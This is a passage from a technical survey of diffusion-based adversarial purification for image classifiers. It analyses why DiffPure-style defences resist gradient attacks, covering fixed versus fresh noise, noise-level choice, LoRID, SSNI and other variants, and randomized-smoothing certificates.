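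The Gaussian model gives a reason why the reverse noise plays the larger role. In a direction where a share r of a shift survives the random sampler, the forward noise, which has variance σ², shrinks by the factor r and adds r²σ² to the variance of the output. The reverse process adds the remaining uncertainty about the clean image, rσ², which is always larger because r is below 1. As a rough check with real networks, the compression rates from the previous section can be used to estimate both contributions. On colour values from 0 to 1, the forward noise should contribute a total variance of about 4.7 and the reverse noise about 7.0, or 11.7 together. Liu and Wei measured a spread of 3.28, which corresponds to a variance of 10.8.

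### Removal and randomness

Liu and Wei write the measured robustness as a sum:

robust accuracy with fresh noise = robust accuracy with fixed noise + randomness residual

The first term measures the protection that remains when the attacker knows every draw. The second measures what the attacker loses by not knowing them. The equation is true by definition, because the residual is the difference between the two accuracies. It is useful only if each term follows from something measurable, and most of the paper is about showing that it does.

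The residual depends on the attack as well as the purifier. For the same CIFAR-10 purifier, it is 48 points under the plain attack and 36 under the averaged one. Liu, Liu and colleagues used fewer draws but steps about seven times as large, and found a residual of 30 points for their purifier. A stronger averaged attack lowered accuracy with fresh noise to 41.02%, which would reduce the residual to 24 points. The share of robust accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the draws varies less, from a third to about two-fifths across all four comparisons.

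Even that share comes partly from the classifier, which tolerates very small changes by itself. An image can survive the fixed-noise test with part of the shift still in it, as long as the purifier shrinks the shift to a size the classifier tolerates. The fixed-noise figures are also upper estimates, like any robust accuracy. The two groups started from the same published CIFAR-10 diffusion model but got 23.7% and 16.80%, with different classifiers and attack settings.

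### Why averaging misses the worst direction

Liu and Wei argue that expectation over transformation produces a transfer attack. The method averages the gradient over many draws to account for randomness, so the attacker optimises the perturbation against an averaged purifier, but the defender runs a single random instance.

They tested this by building perturbations against one fixed noise draw and evaluating them on a different one. Accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet, not far from the accuracies under the plain attack with fresh noise. Perturbations built for the same image under two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. The averaged attack's perturbation reached a correlation of 0.17 with the best perturbation for a particular draw.

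A simple model shows why more averaging has limited value. Suppose the best perturbations for different draws have equal length and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The average of n of them then has a correlation with the best perturbation for a new draw of

ρ / √(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.08 and n = 15 this gives 0.22, a little above the measured 0.17. With infinitely many draws it approaches √ρ, about 0.29, so even a perfect average would be only weakly aligned with the worst direction for the draw that the defender uses. The numbers are approximate because they describe gradients, not finished perturbations, but the ceiling is consistent with the results of Li, Sun and colleagues, who gained nothing by going from 20 draws to 40. Similarly, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that as they increased the number of draws, the averaged direction moved closer to the fixed-noise direction and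 accuracy fell, but both changes slowed.

A correlation of 0.08 is small, but it is well above the roughly 0.02 magnitude typical of two random directions in 3,072 dimensions. The worst directions for different draws therefore share a weak common component, which can be found by averaging. That component is enough to lower the DDPM purifier's accuracy from about 86% to 47%. The component specific to a single draw causes much of the remaining drop.

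To link correlation with accuracy, Liu and Wei model the set of successful attack directions as a cap on a sphere, centred on the worst direction. A perturbation fools the classifier exactly when its component along that direction exceeds a threshold. The model predicts that accuracy will drop suddenly as a perturbation turns from a random direction towards the worst one. They checked this on the classifier without a purifier, mixing the worst perturbation for each of 1,000 images with 100 random ones. For a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% while the weight on the worst direction rose by only about 0.11.

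With the purifier in place, attacks that correlated more strongly with the fixed-noise attack also left a smaller residual, as the model predicts. But no real attack had a correlation between 0.2 and 1. Liu and Wei filled that range with mixtures of the worst direction and random ones, for which the residual fell smoothly to zero. This supports the model, although a real attack in that range could behave differently. They acknowledge that attacks also exploit curvature in the decision boundary, which the cap model leaves out.

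The loss surfaces that Liu, Liu and colleagues plotted are consistent with this account. The classifier's loss rises steeply along the fixed-noise direction and much more gently along the averaged one. In an adversarially trained classifier, the loss stays fairly flat in every direction, so randomness has no steep direction to mask.

### Is the forward noise needed?

In Liu and Wei's fixed-noise test, a reverse-only purifier, which skips the forward noise, had 34.9% accuracy at step 100, against 23.7% for the standard DDPM purifier. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 87.2% against 85.5%. This suggests that the forward noise doesn't remove most of the perturbation, because a purifier without it should then do badly.

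The one-step formula for Gaussian data makes this less surprising, because its σ is the noise level that the denoiser assumes. A denoiser set to step 100 treats small deviations from typical images as probable noise and reduces them, whether or not anyone added noise. So the forward noise itself mostly adds randomness and damages the picture. Why the reverse-only purifier compresses even more than DDPM remains unexplained.

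Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, had already proposed dropping the forward step. Their purifier, COUP, runs only the random reverse process and pushes the image towards ones that the classifier labels with confidence. They argue that the reverse process contains enough noise to submerge a perturbation, and that forward noise only raises the risk of changing the content. In one of their examples, DiffPure turned a frog into something like a bird. The reverse-only version instead smoothed away detail such as an aeroplane's wing.

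Zhang and colleagues report that the reverse-only process was more robust than DiffPure even without the classifier's confidence push, and that full COUP reached 73.05% under AutoAttack against DiffPure's 70.64%. Both comparisons rest on adjoint gradients, the method that had overstated DiffPure's robustness by more than 20 points. With exact gradients and averaging, Liu, Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, 50.78% for COUP and 55.96% for DiffPure. The confidence push may be the cause, so this result doesn't show that dropping the forward step hurts, but the evidence that Zhang and colleagues offered for a gain no longer holds.

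*NADD* does the opposite, adding more noise in both the forward and the reverse process, and reports higher robustness. Both results can be right, because they may concern different terms of the sum. Removing the forward noise improved removal of the perturbation in the fixed-noise test, but it also leaves the attacker with less randomness to overcome. By the Gaussian estimate above, the output would lose about 40% of its random variance. The reverse-only purifier's robustness to a strong averaged attack with fresh noise is therefore unknown.

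### Predicting accuracy from compression

If removal explains the fixed-noise accuracy, we should be able to predict that accuracy from the compression rate, the share of a random perturbation's length that survives purification. Liu and Wei made such a prediction without attacking the purifier. For each test image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier without the purifier. A compression rate of 0.231 reduces a budget of 8/255 to an effective 1.8/255 or so, so the predicted accuracy is the share of images whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than that.

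| Purifier on CIFAR-10, step 100 | Compression rate | Effective budget | Predicted accuracy | Predicted, around purified images | Measured with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 1.8/255 | 27.8% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse-only | 0.195 | 1.6/255 | 45.3% | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 2.2/255 | 10.2% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The second prediction repeats the search around the purified clean images, because the classifier operates on purified images. Both predictions rank the three purifiers correctly. The same relation held across samplers and noise levels, with all the results close to a single S-shaped curve that falls steeply around a compression rate of 0.2. The curve has this shape because the sizes of the smallest perturbations that fool the classifier roughly follow a bell curve, apart from a group of images it misclassifies without any attack. As the compression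 rate goes to zero, the curve approaches the clean accuracy.

Predicted accuracy drops by 35 points between effective budgets of 1.6/255 and 2.2/255, so a small difference in how much a purifier removes makes a large difference in robustness. For the same reason, a small error in the compression rate causes a large error in predicted accuracy. The measured accuracy of the reverse-only purifier is ten points below the first prediction, but a compression rate of about 0.22 instead of 0.195 would account for the difference. For DDPM, a rate of about 0.24 instead of 0.231 would match the measured accuracy.

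That is a surprisingly small correction for rates measured on random perturbations, perhaps because two effects partly cancel. An adversarial perturbation probably keeps more of its length than a random one, but what remains must lie in directions that the purifier lets through, and the classifier may not be weakest in those directions. A search against the bare classifier has no such restriction. Nobody has measured the two effects separately, so the close match for DDIM could be partly luck.

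ImageNet is a harder test for the method. Liu and Wei predict 42% to 46% for DDPM, 38% to 40% for the continuous random sampler that DiffPure uses, and at most 1% for DPM-Solver with 20 steps, and they leave these predictions for others to check. Their one fixed-noise result on ImageNet, 29.5%, is well below the DDPM prediction even though it comes from a weak attack. The two experiments may not be comparable, because their purifiers had clean accuracies of 68.5% and 73.6%, but the low result is still a reason not to rely on the CIFAR-10 curve for other datasets.

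### Is randomness an artefact or a defence?

Liu and Wei interpret the randomness residual as gradient masking, in which the defence hides the useful gradient but leaves the weakness in place. In line with this, *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. For every defence it covers, a deterministic version was as robust as the random one.

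A purifier can be made deterministic in more than one way, which may explain why that finding seems to conflict with the collapse under fixed noise. A defender can fix one noise draw, but the fixed-noise test shows how weak the result is if the attacker learns the draw. The defender can also run the purifier many times and take a vote, which gives a nearly deterministic answer without relying on any single draw. Liu, Liu and colleagues make a related point about randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. They argue that averaging over noise may smooth the loss surface, but that a single noisy run, which is what DiffPure normally makes, does not.

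Liu, Liu and colleagues regard the randomness as a real source of robustness. In their view, an attacker who knows the weights but not the draws faces the system as it would run in practice. An attacker could realistically know the draws only by knowing the seed or the initial state of the random number generator. The researchers also tested an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows that the purifier will use one of 128 sets of draws and attacks their average. The loss rose much less than under an attack on a single known set. The 2019 guidelines warned that a huge number of possible draws need not make a defence much harder to attack, since a perturbation that works on a moderate number of them often works on the rest. This is only partly true of diffusion purifiers, because the component common to different draws is real but weak.

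Adding randomness also raised the measured robustness directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues added an extra random correction to each of DiffPure's reverse steps, which raised accuracy under the averaged attack from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%. They count computation as a further obstacle for attackers, since a strong averaged attack on 1,024 ImageNet pictures took about seven days on eight graphics cards. That protects against casual attackers, but it also makes reliable evaluation slow, and DiffPure's first figures were so high because the evaluation used too little computation.

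Both readings are defensible, but for different purposes. The fixed-noise figure is a better measure of how much of a perturbation the purifier removes, because it doesn't depend on lucky noise draws. The averaged attack is a better measure of how often a single attacked image gets through a system that draws fresh noise for every query, which is about 46% for DiffPure.

The second figure assumes that the attacker has one try. Suppose a perturbed image fools the purified classifier in 20% of random draws. A test with one draw per image would usually count that image as a success for the defence. But an attacker who can submit it ten times, with fresh noise each time, has an 89% chance of getting the wrong label at least once. Fresh noise therefore gives the attacker more chances when one wrong answer is enough, such as when trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter. A deterministic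 purifier with a secret fixed draw would return the same answer all ten times.

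## How much noise should be added?

DiffPure requires the defender to choose one number, the purification level t*. If t* is too low, the denoiser treats most of the perturbation as part of the image and passes it on to the classifier. If t* is too high, the noise also hides the features that identify the class, and the denoiser produces a plausible image of something else.

The two-image world from the section on why a shift can remain shows both costs in numbers. The images lie 4 apart on the −1 to 1 scale, and an attacker moves one of them 2.15 straight towards the other. The table gives the share of noise draws in which an ideal denoiser favours the wrong image:

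| t* | Effective noise σ | Wrong image favoured, no attack | Wrong image favoured, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | almost never | 67% |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 3.41 | 28% | 52% |

In this setting, noise weakens the attack only by pushing the prediction toward a random guess, which also lowers accuracy on clean images. The tradeoff is better for real images because much of a perturbation can lie in off-manifold directions, where the denoiser can remove it with almost no damage to the image.

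### DiffPure's bound

Nie and colleagues put the cost of noise into their second theorem. Let x̂ be the purified image and x the clean original, and suppose that the score the network returns is never longer than C_s/2. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − p,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1)·C_p + γ·C_s

where γ is half the noise rate β(t), added up from 0 to t*. The terms mean the following:

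- ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation.
- √(e^(2γ) − 1)·C_p covers the random noise. Because ᾱ = e^(−2γ), the square root is exactly the effective noise σ. For an image with d colour values, C_p = √(2d + 4√(d·ln(1/p)) + 4·ln(1/p)), which is slightly more than √(2d). The 2 appears because the forward process and the random reverse process each contribute noise of size σ.
- γ·C_s limits how far the network's own corrections can carry the picture.

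On CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, with p = 5%, the noise term is about 27.5 on the −1 to 1 scale. The score of a noised image at step 100 has length around 170, so C_s is at least 340 and the last term is at least 19. Adding 2.15 for the perturbation brings the bound to about 48. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are about 39 apart, so a purifier could replace the image with an unrelated one and still satisfy the theorem. Liu and Wei measured a distance of 7.3 on the same scale.

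The bound's looseness matters less than how it changes with t*. Every term stays the same or grows as t* rises, so the bound is smallest at t* = 0, where it equals ‖δ‖ and the purifier returns the attacked image unchanged. Choosing t* to minimize the bound would therefore mean not purifying at all. This happens because the proof bounds the score's length but not its direction. Only the score can cancel δ, but it enters the bound purely as a possible source of error.

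Nie and colleagues therefore use their other theorem, about the divergence between populations, to show the benefit of noise, and conclude that a "sweet spot" must lie between the two effects. No formula combines the two theorems, because one is about populations and the other is about a single image. They find the value of t* by experiment.

For Gaussian data, one formula can hold both halves. Take a direction in which clean images have variance λ, let a be the component of the perturbation along it, and let r = λ/(λ + σ²) be the share of a shift that survives. The average squared error of the one-step estimate in that direction is then

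r²a² + rσ²

The term r²a² is the squared error left by the perturbation, and it falls as the noise grows. The term rσ² is the blur from the noise, and it rises from 0 towards λ. With a = 0.5 and t* = 0.1, purification reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.011 in a narrow direction (λ = 0.01) but increases it from 0.25 to 0.30 in a wide direction (λ = 1).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best noise level, σ² = 2a² − λ. If λ is larger than 2a², the best choice is no noise. The right amount of noise therefore depends on the direction and the attack, but DiffPure uses the same amount for all of them. Squared error is only a stand-in for what a classifier does with the image, but it shows why a single t* has to be a compromise.

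### Noising as a communication channel

Zollicoffer and colleagues bound the error from both sides. They treat noising as a Gaussian channel, the standard model in communication theory for a signal that arrives with Gaussian noise on top. Its quality depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ᾱ/(1−ᾱ) = 1/σ², which is about 8.6 at t* = 0.1 and 0.66 at t* = 0.3. The function MMSE(SNR), the minimum mean squared error, is the error that the best possible receiver still makes. Their bounds are

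MMSE(SNR) − ‖δ‖ ≤ E‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ MMSE(SNR) + e + ‖δ‖

where e is the amount by which the trained network falls short of that best receiver.

The lower bound adds a minimum level of damage to DiffPure's theorem. Even a perfect denoiser cannot restore what the noise has hidden, and more noise raises this minimum. Taken literally, the inequality compares a length with a squared length, but it makes sense with the root mean squared error in place of MMSE. On the 0 to 1 scale, the distances that Liu and Wei measured imply that an ideal one-step denoiser would have an error of about 2.5 at t* = 0.1. An image attacked with a perturbation of length 1.08 would then typically end up at least 1.5 from its original.

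Both bounds again include the full length of the perturbation δ, so a stronger attack only widens the gap between them. Neither bound has a term for the removal of δ.

The paper also prints an explicit formula for the error:

MMSE(SNR) = 1 − (1/√(2π))·∫ e^(−y²/2)·tanh(SNR − √SNR·y) dy

The minimum error depends on the possible signals, and this formula holds for a signal X that is always −1 or +1. The receiver sees Y = √SNR·X + noise, and the best estimate of X is tanh(√SNR·Y). When X = 1, the quantity inside the tanh is SNR plus √SNR times the noise. The error of the best estimate is 1 minus the average product of the estimate and the true signal, which gives the integral in the formula.

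An image file allows 256 levels for each colour value, not just two, and neighbouring pixels carry information about each other. At t* = 0.1 the printed formula gives an error of 0.005, whereas a Gaussian signal of unit variance gives 1/(1 + SNR), or 0.104, about twenty times as much. The measured distances on CIFAR-10 imply an error of roughly 0.0085 per colour value. This is close to 0.005 only by coincidence, because a real denoiser gets its accuracy from neighbouring pixels. The bounds do not depend on the formula, and Zollicoffer and colleagues switch to the Gaussian version for their own illustration.

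### Settings and measured curves

The usual settings, t* = 0.1 and 0.075 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet, correspond to effective noise of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.52. Nie and colleagues used much more noise on face photographs, where the classifier had to decide whether a person wore glasses and the attacker had a budget of 16/255. Increasing t* from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy from 93.87% to 93.77% and raised robust accuracy under BPDA, a weak attack, from 89.47% to 90.63%. Glasses cover many pixels of a large picture, which probably explains why they remain recognisable under noise that would ruin a CIFAR-10 image.

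On CIFAR-10, the same group varied t* under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, the evaluation that overstated DiffPure's robustness. As t* rose, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and image-warping attacks. In the text, they give the best t* as 0.075 for ℓ∞ and 0.1 for ℓ2, the reverse of the settings in their main comparisons. The two values were probably swapped, because the group infers in the same passage that the ℓ2 attack disturbs images the least and so needs the least noise.

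Whether extra noise is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered DiffPure's clean accuracy by 2.0 points (91.03% to 89.02%) and raised its accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks under BPDA by 4.0 points (77.43% to 81.40%). At these accuracies, the higher noise level gives more correct answers overall only if an attacker has altered more than about a third of the images. A stronger attack would change this threshold.

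Liu and Wei's fixed-noise test gives the cleanest measurements of what noise does to the perturbation. In this test, the attacker knows the purifier's random draws. They used PGD with 40 steps and exact gradients, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In the table, "share left" is the compression rate for random perturbations.

| Step at which denoising starts | DDPM: share left | DDPM: robust accuracy | Reverse-only: share left | Reverse-only: robust accuracy |
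|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.461 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.248 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 0.177 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 0.187 | 39.5% | 0.174 | 46.5% |
| 300 | 0.185 | 40.2% | 0.200 | 42.6% |

At step 10 the purifier gives almost no protection against this attacker, although it already removes nearly half the length of a random perturbation. Most of the gain comes between steps 50 and 150, and the DDPM purifier gains almost nothing after step 200.

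Adding the DDPM purifier at step 100 lowered the classifier's clean accuracy by about nine points, from 94.8% to 85.5% on the same 1,000 images. The loss grows with t*, and it also limits how well compression predicts robustness. For example, a purifier that turned every image into the same grey square would compress perfectly, but the classifier could no longer tell the images apart. Liu and Wei found that the prediction works while clean accuracy stays near its original level, roughly up to step 100, and drifts at higher noise.

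The Gaussian model does not predict the flattening after step 200, because in that model more noise always removes more of the shift. One possible reason for the flattening is that heavy noise leaves more images that could have come from several originals, and a denoiser can enlarge the shift in such images. The reverse-only purifier adds no initial noise, so at a setting of 300 its network is set for far more noise than the picture contains, which may be why it does worse there than at 200. The figures at high steps are also less certain, because gradients through hundreds of network evaluations can vanish or explode and make an attack look weaker than it is. Liu and Wei suspect this happened at step 300.

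Li, Sun and colleagues varied the number of forward steps in a purifier with fresh noise. They attacked it using PGD with 200 steps, exact gradients and 20 noise draws per step, a much stronger version of the usual attack. As the number of forward steps grew, clean accuracy kept falling and robustness kept rising. At 100 forward steps, clean accuracy was 90.49% and robust accuracy was 45.83%.

That disagrees with the rise and fall in DiffPure's original curves, probably because of differences in the attacks. Robust accuracy has to fall eventually, since at t* = 1 nothing of the image is left and a ten-class classifier is right about 10% of the time. But weak attacks overestimate robust accuracy most at low noise, where much of the adversarial shift remains, so the apparent peak moves towards low noise. Under better attacks, the most robust setting for CIFAR-10 is above DiffPure's t* = 0.1,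 which lowers clean accuracy further.

Accuracy also depends on the sampler. With 100 noising steps and 100 denoising steps, DDIM was less robust than DDPM but kept 93.50% clean accuracy, three points more. Cutting the denoising steps from 100 to 5 at the same noise level barely affected DDIM, but lowered DDPM's clean accuracy to 68.75% and its robust accuracy to 31.25%. Li, Sun and colleagues attribute DDIM's stability to the fact that its reverse process adds no fresh noise.

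### Many small rounds

LoRID, the purifier of Zollicoffer and colleagues, replaces one large dose of noise with many small ones. Instead of noising to step t and denoising once, it runs L rounds, each of which goes only to step t/L and back. Both procedures use t network evaluations in total. The accompanying theorem bounds the final error by

L·(MMSE at step t/L + e at step t/L) + ‖δ‖

For a Gaussian signal of unit variance, the MMSE at any step is 1 − ᾱ. LoRID's main CIFAR-10 setting uses 24 rounds of 20 steps, or 480 steps in total. A single pass to step 480 has an MMSE of about 0.90, while 24 times the MMSE at step 20 is about 0.14.

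Most of that advantage comes from the noise schedule. The rate β starts very low and rises, so the first 20 steps add little noise, and repeating them 24 times adds far less than a single pass to step 480. The noise variances of the 24 rounds sum to that of a single pass to about step 111. LoRID at this setting is therefore closer in noise to ordinary DiffPure than its 480 total steps would imply, though it needs more than four times as many network evaluations as a pass to step 111.

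Splitting the noise helps even when the total is the same. In the Gaussian model, each round multiplies a shift by λ/(λ + s²), where s² is the noise variance of one round, and the factors compound:

| Variance λ of the images in a direction | Shift left after one pass to step 111 | Shift left after 24 rounds of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 6.5% | about 0.001% |

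Repetition removes much more of the shift in narrow and medium directions but makes no difference in wide ones, and it affects real details in the same way. With random denoising, each round keeps part of the original detail and replaces the rest with new, plausible detail, so an image that goes through enough rounds loses its connection to the original. An image's class survives longer than its fine detail because noise of s ≈ 0.08 is rarely enough to make another class plausible within one round.

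On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zollicoffer and colleagues report 59.14% robust accuracy for this setting against 46.88% for DiffPure, with clean accuracy of 84.20% against 89.02%. (Another of their tables prints 54.14%, but the 12.26-point gain they state fits 59.14%.) The attack was AutoAttack with exact gradients and 20 noise draws, and the attacker knew t and L. With a larger classifier, they traded the two accuracies against each other:

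- 40 rounds of 10 steps gave 86.90% clean and 59.20% robust accuracy.
- 20 rounds of 25 steps gave 84.60% and 66.40%, with roughly twice the total noise variance.

LoRID improves the trade-off but does not remove it, and the size of the improvement is less certain. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's measured robustness was 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, and the same weakness in AutoAttack may inflate LoRID's results. An attack through 480 network evaluations is also harder to optimise than one through 100.

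At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, LoRID's comparison lists DiffPure at only 64.06% robust accuracy, but two other groups measured it at 75.78% and 79.45% with PGD, so LoRID's own 77.9% may not be an improvement. On ImageNet, 30 rounds of 5 steps reached 56.54% under PGD with gradients from a shortened purifier. The 44.39% listed beside it for DiffPure matches the result Nie and colleagues obtained under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, so the two numbers come from different attacks.

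LoRID can also apply a Tucker decomposition, which adds no noise, before the diffusion model. This extension of the singular value decomposition to arrays with more than two dimensions splits the image into patterns and discards the weakest ones. It helps when the error it introduces, plus the part of δ that remains, is shorter than δ itself, which is more likely for large perturbations. At 32/255 it raised robust accuracy from 69.87% to 78.04%, but at 8/255 it made almost no difference. The attacker in these tests did not know about the purifier, so the results are weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who does.

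### A noise level for each image

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that no single t* suits every image. In one example, DiffPure at step 100 turned a dog into an image that the classifier labeled a frog, while step 60 preserved the dog. Another image still contained its perturbation after step 100 and needed more noise.

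Their method, SSNI, estimates how far an image lies from clean data and sets the noise accordingly. It uses the score for this, because the score tends to be longer for images in unlikely regions. Its length on CIFAR-10 grew with the size of the perturbation. A score taken at one noise level depends heavily on that level, so SSNI averages the score over levels from 0 to 20 and takes the length N of the average. The noise level for an image x is then

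t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + e^(−(N(x) − μ)/τ))

Here μ is the mean of N over 5,000 clean images, and τ controls how sharply the noise level responds to N. An image whose N equals μ gets half of t* + b, and a highly suspicious image gets nearly all of it. Without b, the level could never exceed DiffPure's t*. The paper calls b a bias term, but b is an offset to the noise level and is unrelated to the residual bias, which is the shift left after purification.

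Sun and colleagues tested SSNI on CIFAR-10 with a PGD attack designed for the complete defence. The attack used 200 steps, 20 noise draws and gradients from a shortened purifier. Four of the rows below come from that test, and the last comes from the LoRID paper, which used a different attack.

| Purifier on CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
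| DiffPure, same level for all images | 89.71% | 47.98% | PGD |
| DiffPure with SSNI | 93.29% | 48.63% | PGD |
| Lee and Kim's gradual rounds | 90.10% | 56.05% | PGD |
| Gradual rounds with SSNI | 93.55% | 56.45% | PGD |
| LoRID, 24 rounds of 20 steps | 84.20% | 59.14% | AutoAttack |

SSNI raised DiffPure's clean accuracy by 3.6 points but did not measurably change its robustness, since the 0.65-point difference is about the size of the run-to-run variation. This fits the mechanism, which mainly avoids adding unnecessary noise to clean images. On ImageNet at 4/255, under a shorter attack with 20 PGD steps, clean accuracy rose from 68.23% to 70.25% and robust accuracy from 30.34% to 33.66%.

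The rows for gradual rounds support LoRID's main idea in a test run by other researchers. Lee and Kim's purifier also repeats short rounds of noising and denoising, with a schedule tuned by hand. Under the same attack, it was eight points more robust than DiffPure, and it was no less accurate on clean images. Adding SSNI also raised clean accuracy, so the two improvements largely add together.

A larger b generally lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, so any single setting of SSNI still involves a trade-off between the two. SSNI also gives the attacker a new target, because a perturbation that fools the classifier while keeping the score's norm small would receive too little noise. The noise level is a whole number of steps, and gradients do not pass directly through such a choice, so a gradient attack may miss these perturbations even when it runs through the whole defence.

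On one graphics card, SSNI increased the time to process an image from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds on ImageNet.

### A noise level for each region

*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu et al., 2025) varies the noise within each image instead of between images. It assumes that a perturbation does most of its harm in the regions the classifier relies on, so it adds strong noise to those regions and weak noise elsewhere to preserve detail.

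The method uses the classifier's activations to choose the regions. For each of the classifier's main blocks, it combines the activations across channels into a map, enlarges the map to the size of the image, and marks the pixels above a threshold. The mask contains every pixel marked for at least one block. The forward process runs to a high level t_l inside the mask and to a lower level t_s outside it.

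An ordinary diffusion model needs the same noise level across the whole image, so the reverse process has two stages. Between t_l and t_s, the method fills in the masked region as if it were missing. At each step, the network predicts the pixels inside the mask, while the pixels outside come from the input image with the matching amount of noise added. (The paper's printed equation reverses the mask, but its text describes the procedure given here.) Below t_s, the noise level is the same everywhere and denoising continues as usual.

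When a diffusion model fills in a missing part of an image step by step, the new content tends to match the surrounding texture but make no sense in the picture as a whole. The known remedy is to add noise back and denoise again many times at each step. Pei and colleagues replace this with one jump back by 10 noise levels and a single deterministic step forward, which needs only one extra network evaluation per step and cuts time and memory by about 90%. This also makes it practical to run strong attacks against the defense. On CIFAR-10, Pei and colleagues report better results than most adversarial training and purification methods under PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise draws, again with gradients from a shortened purifier. They report the same on ImageNet with 20 steps.

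The design has a weakness similar to that of guided purification. The network fills the masked region using the surrounding pixels as context. Those pixels come from the attacked image with little noise added, so a shift in them can influence the region that the method was meant to clean. The mask also depends on how the classifier responds to the attacked image, so a perturbation might move the mask away from the pixels that matter. An attack aimed at the mask would test this.

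### More noise, with a correction

*NADD*, which raises the noise in both processes, accepts the damage that strong noise causes and tries to repair it with a correction.

In the fixed-noise results for DDPM, the share of a random perturbation that survives levels off near 0.19 at step 200, so adding more forward noise beyond that step should remove little more. The higher robustness reported for *NADD* may therefore come from the added randomness instead. Testing *NADD* with fixed noise would separate the two effects. If it stayed robust when the attacker knew every noise draw, its correction would be allowing the purifier to use noise levels that are too destructive for DiffPure.

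## When can the remaining shift be proved harmless?

Every robust accuracy quoted so far comes from an attack, and a better attack can lower it. A certificate gives a distance for one image within which no perturbation can change the classifier's answer. Randomized smoothing produces such certificates. Like diffusion purification, it starts by adding Gaussian noise to the input. The noise limits how much a perturbation of a given length can change the classifier's vote over many noisy copies, so the guarantee holds even if the perturbation isn't removed.

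### The vote and its radius

Take any classifier f, which may contain a denoiser as its first stage. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies every noised copy with f, and returns the most frequent label. Let A be the winning label for the clean image x, and let p be the probability that f gives this label to a noised copy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* contains the proof that, if p is above 1/2, the vote still returns A for every perturbed image x + δ with

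‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof compares two Gaussian clouds, the noised copies of x and the noised copies of x + δ. They have the same shape, and their centres are ‖δ‖ apart. Some region of the space of noisy images carries the label A, and all we know about it is that the first cloud has a share p of its mass there. The proof finds the smallest share that the second cloud could have there:

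1. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst region contains the points that are most probable under the first cloud relative to the second.
2. For Gaussians of equal spread, that ratio depends only on a point's component along δ. The worst region is therefore a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. To hold a share p of the first cloud, the boundary must lie a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x.
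4. The second cloud starts ‖δ‖ closer to that boundary, so its share of the region is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function.
5. This share is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The total variation distance between the two clouds also gives a certificate, but a weaker one. For p = 0.99, it guarantees that the vote is unchanged only for shifts up to 1.32σ, compared with 2.33σ for the half-space argument, which uses the value of p.

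The proof does not involve a denoiser. The noised copies of the perturbed image are still centred on x + δ, and the certificate would hold even if f carried the whole shift through to its last layer. Cohen and colleagues mention the interpretation that large noise can "drown out" a small perturbation, but their theorem does not depend on it. They also show that nobody can enlarge the radius without knowing more about f than its vote shares, because for any δ beyond the radius, some classifier with the same p changes its vote.

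The guarantee covers only the vote over many runs. Inside the radius, a single run returns A with a probability above 1/2, but possibly only slightly above. With p = 0.99 and a perturbation half as long as the radius, that probability is at least about 88%. DiffPure would have to run many times per image for the certificate to apply.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noised copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 new ones to find a lower confidence bound on p. If the bound is above 1/2, they put it into the formula, and otherwise the procedure abstains. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 0.1%. Even if all n copies agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius at about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies and 3.2σ for 10,000.

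Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the procedure labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

### A diffusion model as the denoiser

An ordinary classifier does badly on heavily noised pictures, so its p is low. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training the classifier on noisy images, and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A later method, denoised smoothing, kept the classifier unchanged and trained a denoiser to go in front of it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model that already existed:

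1. Choose σ and find the step t at which the effective noise equals σ.
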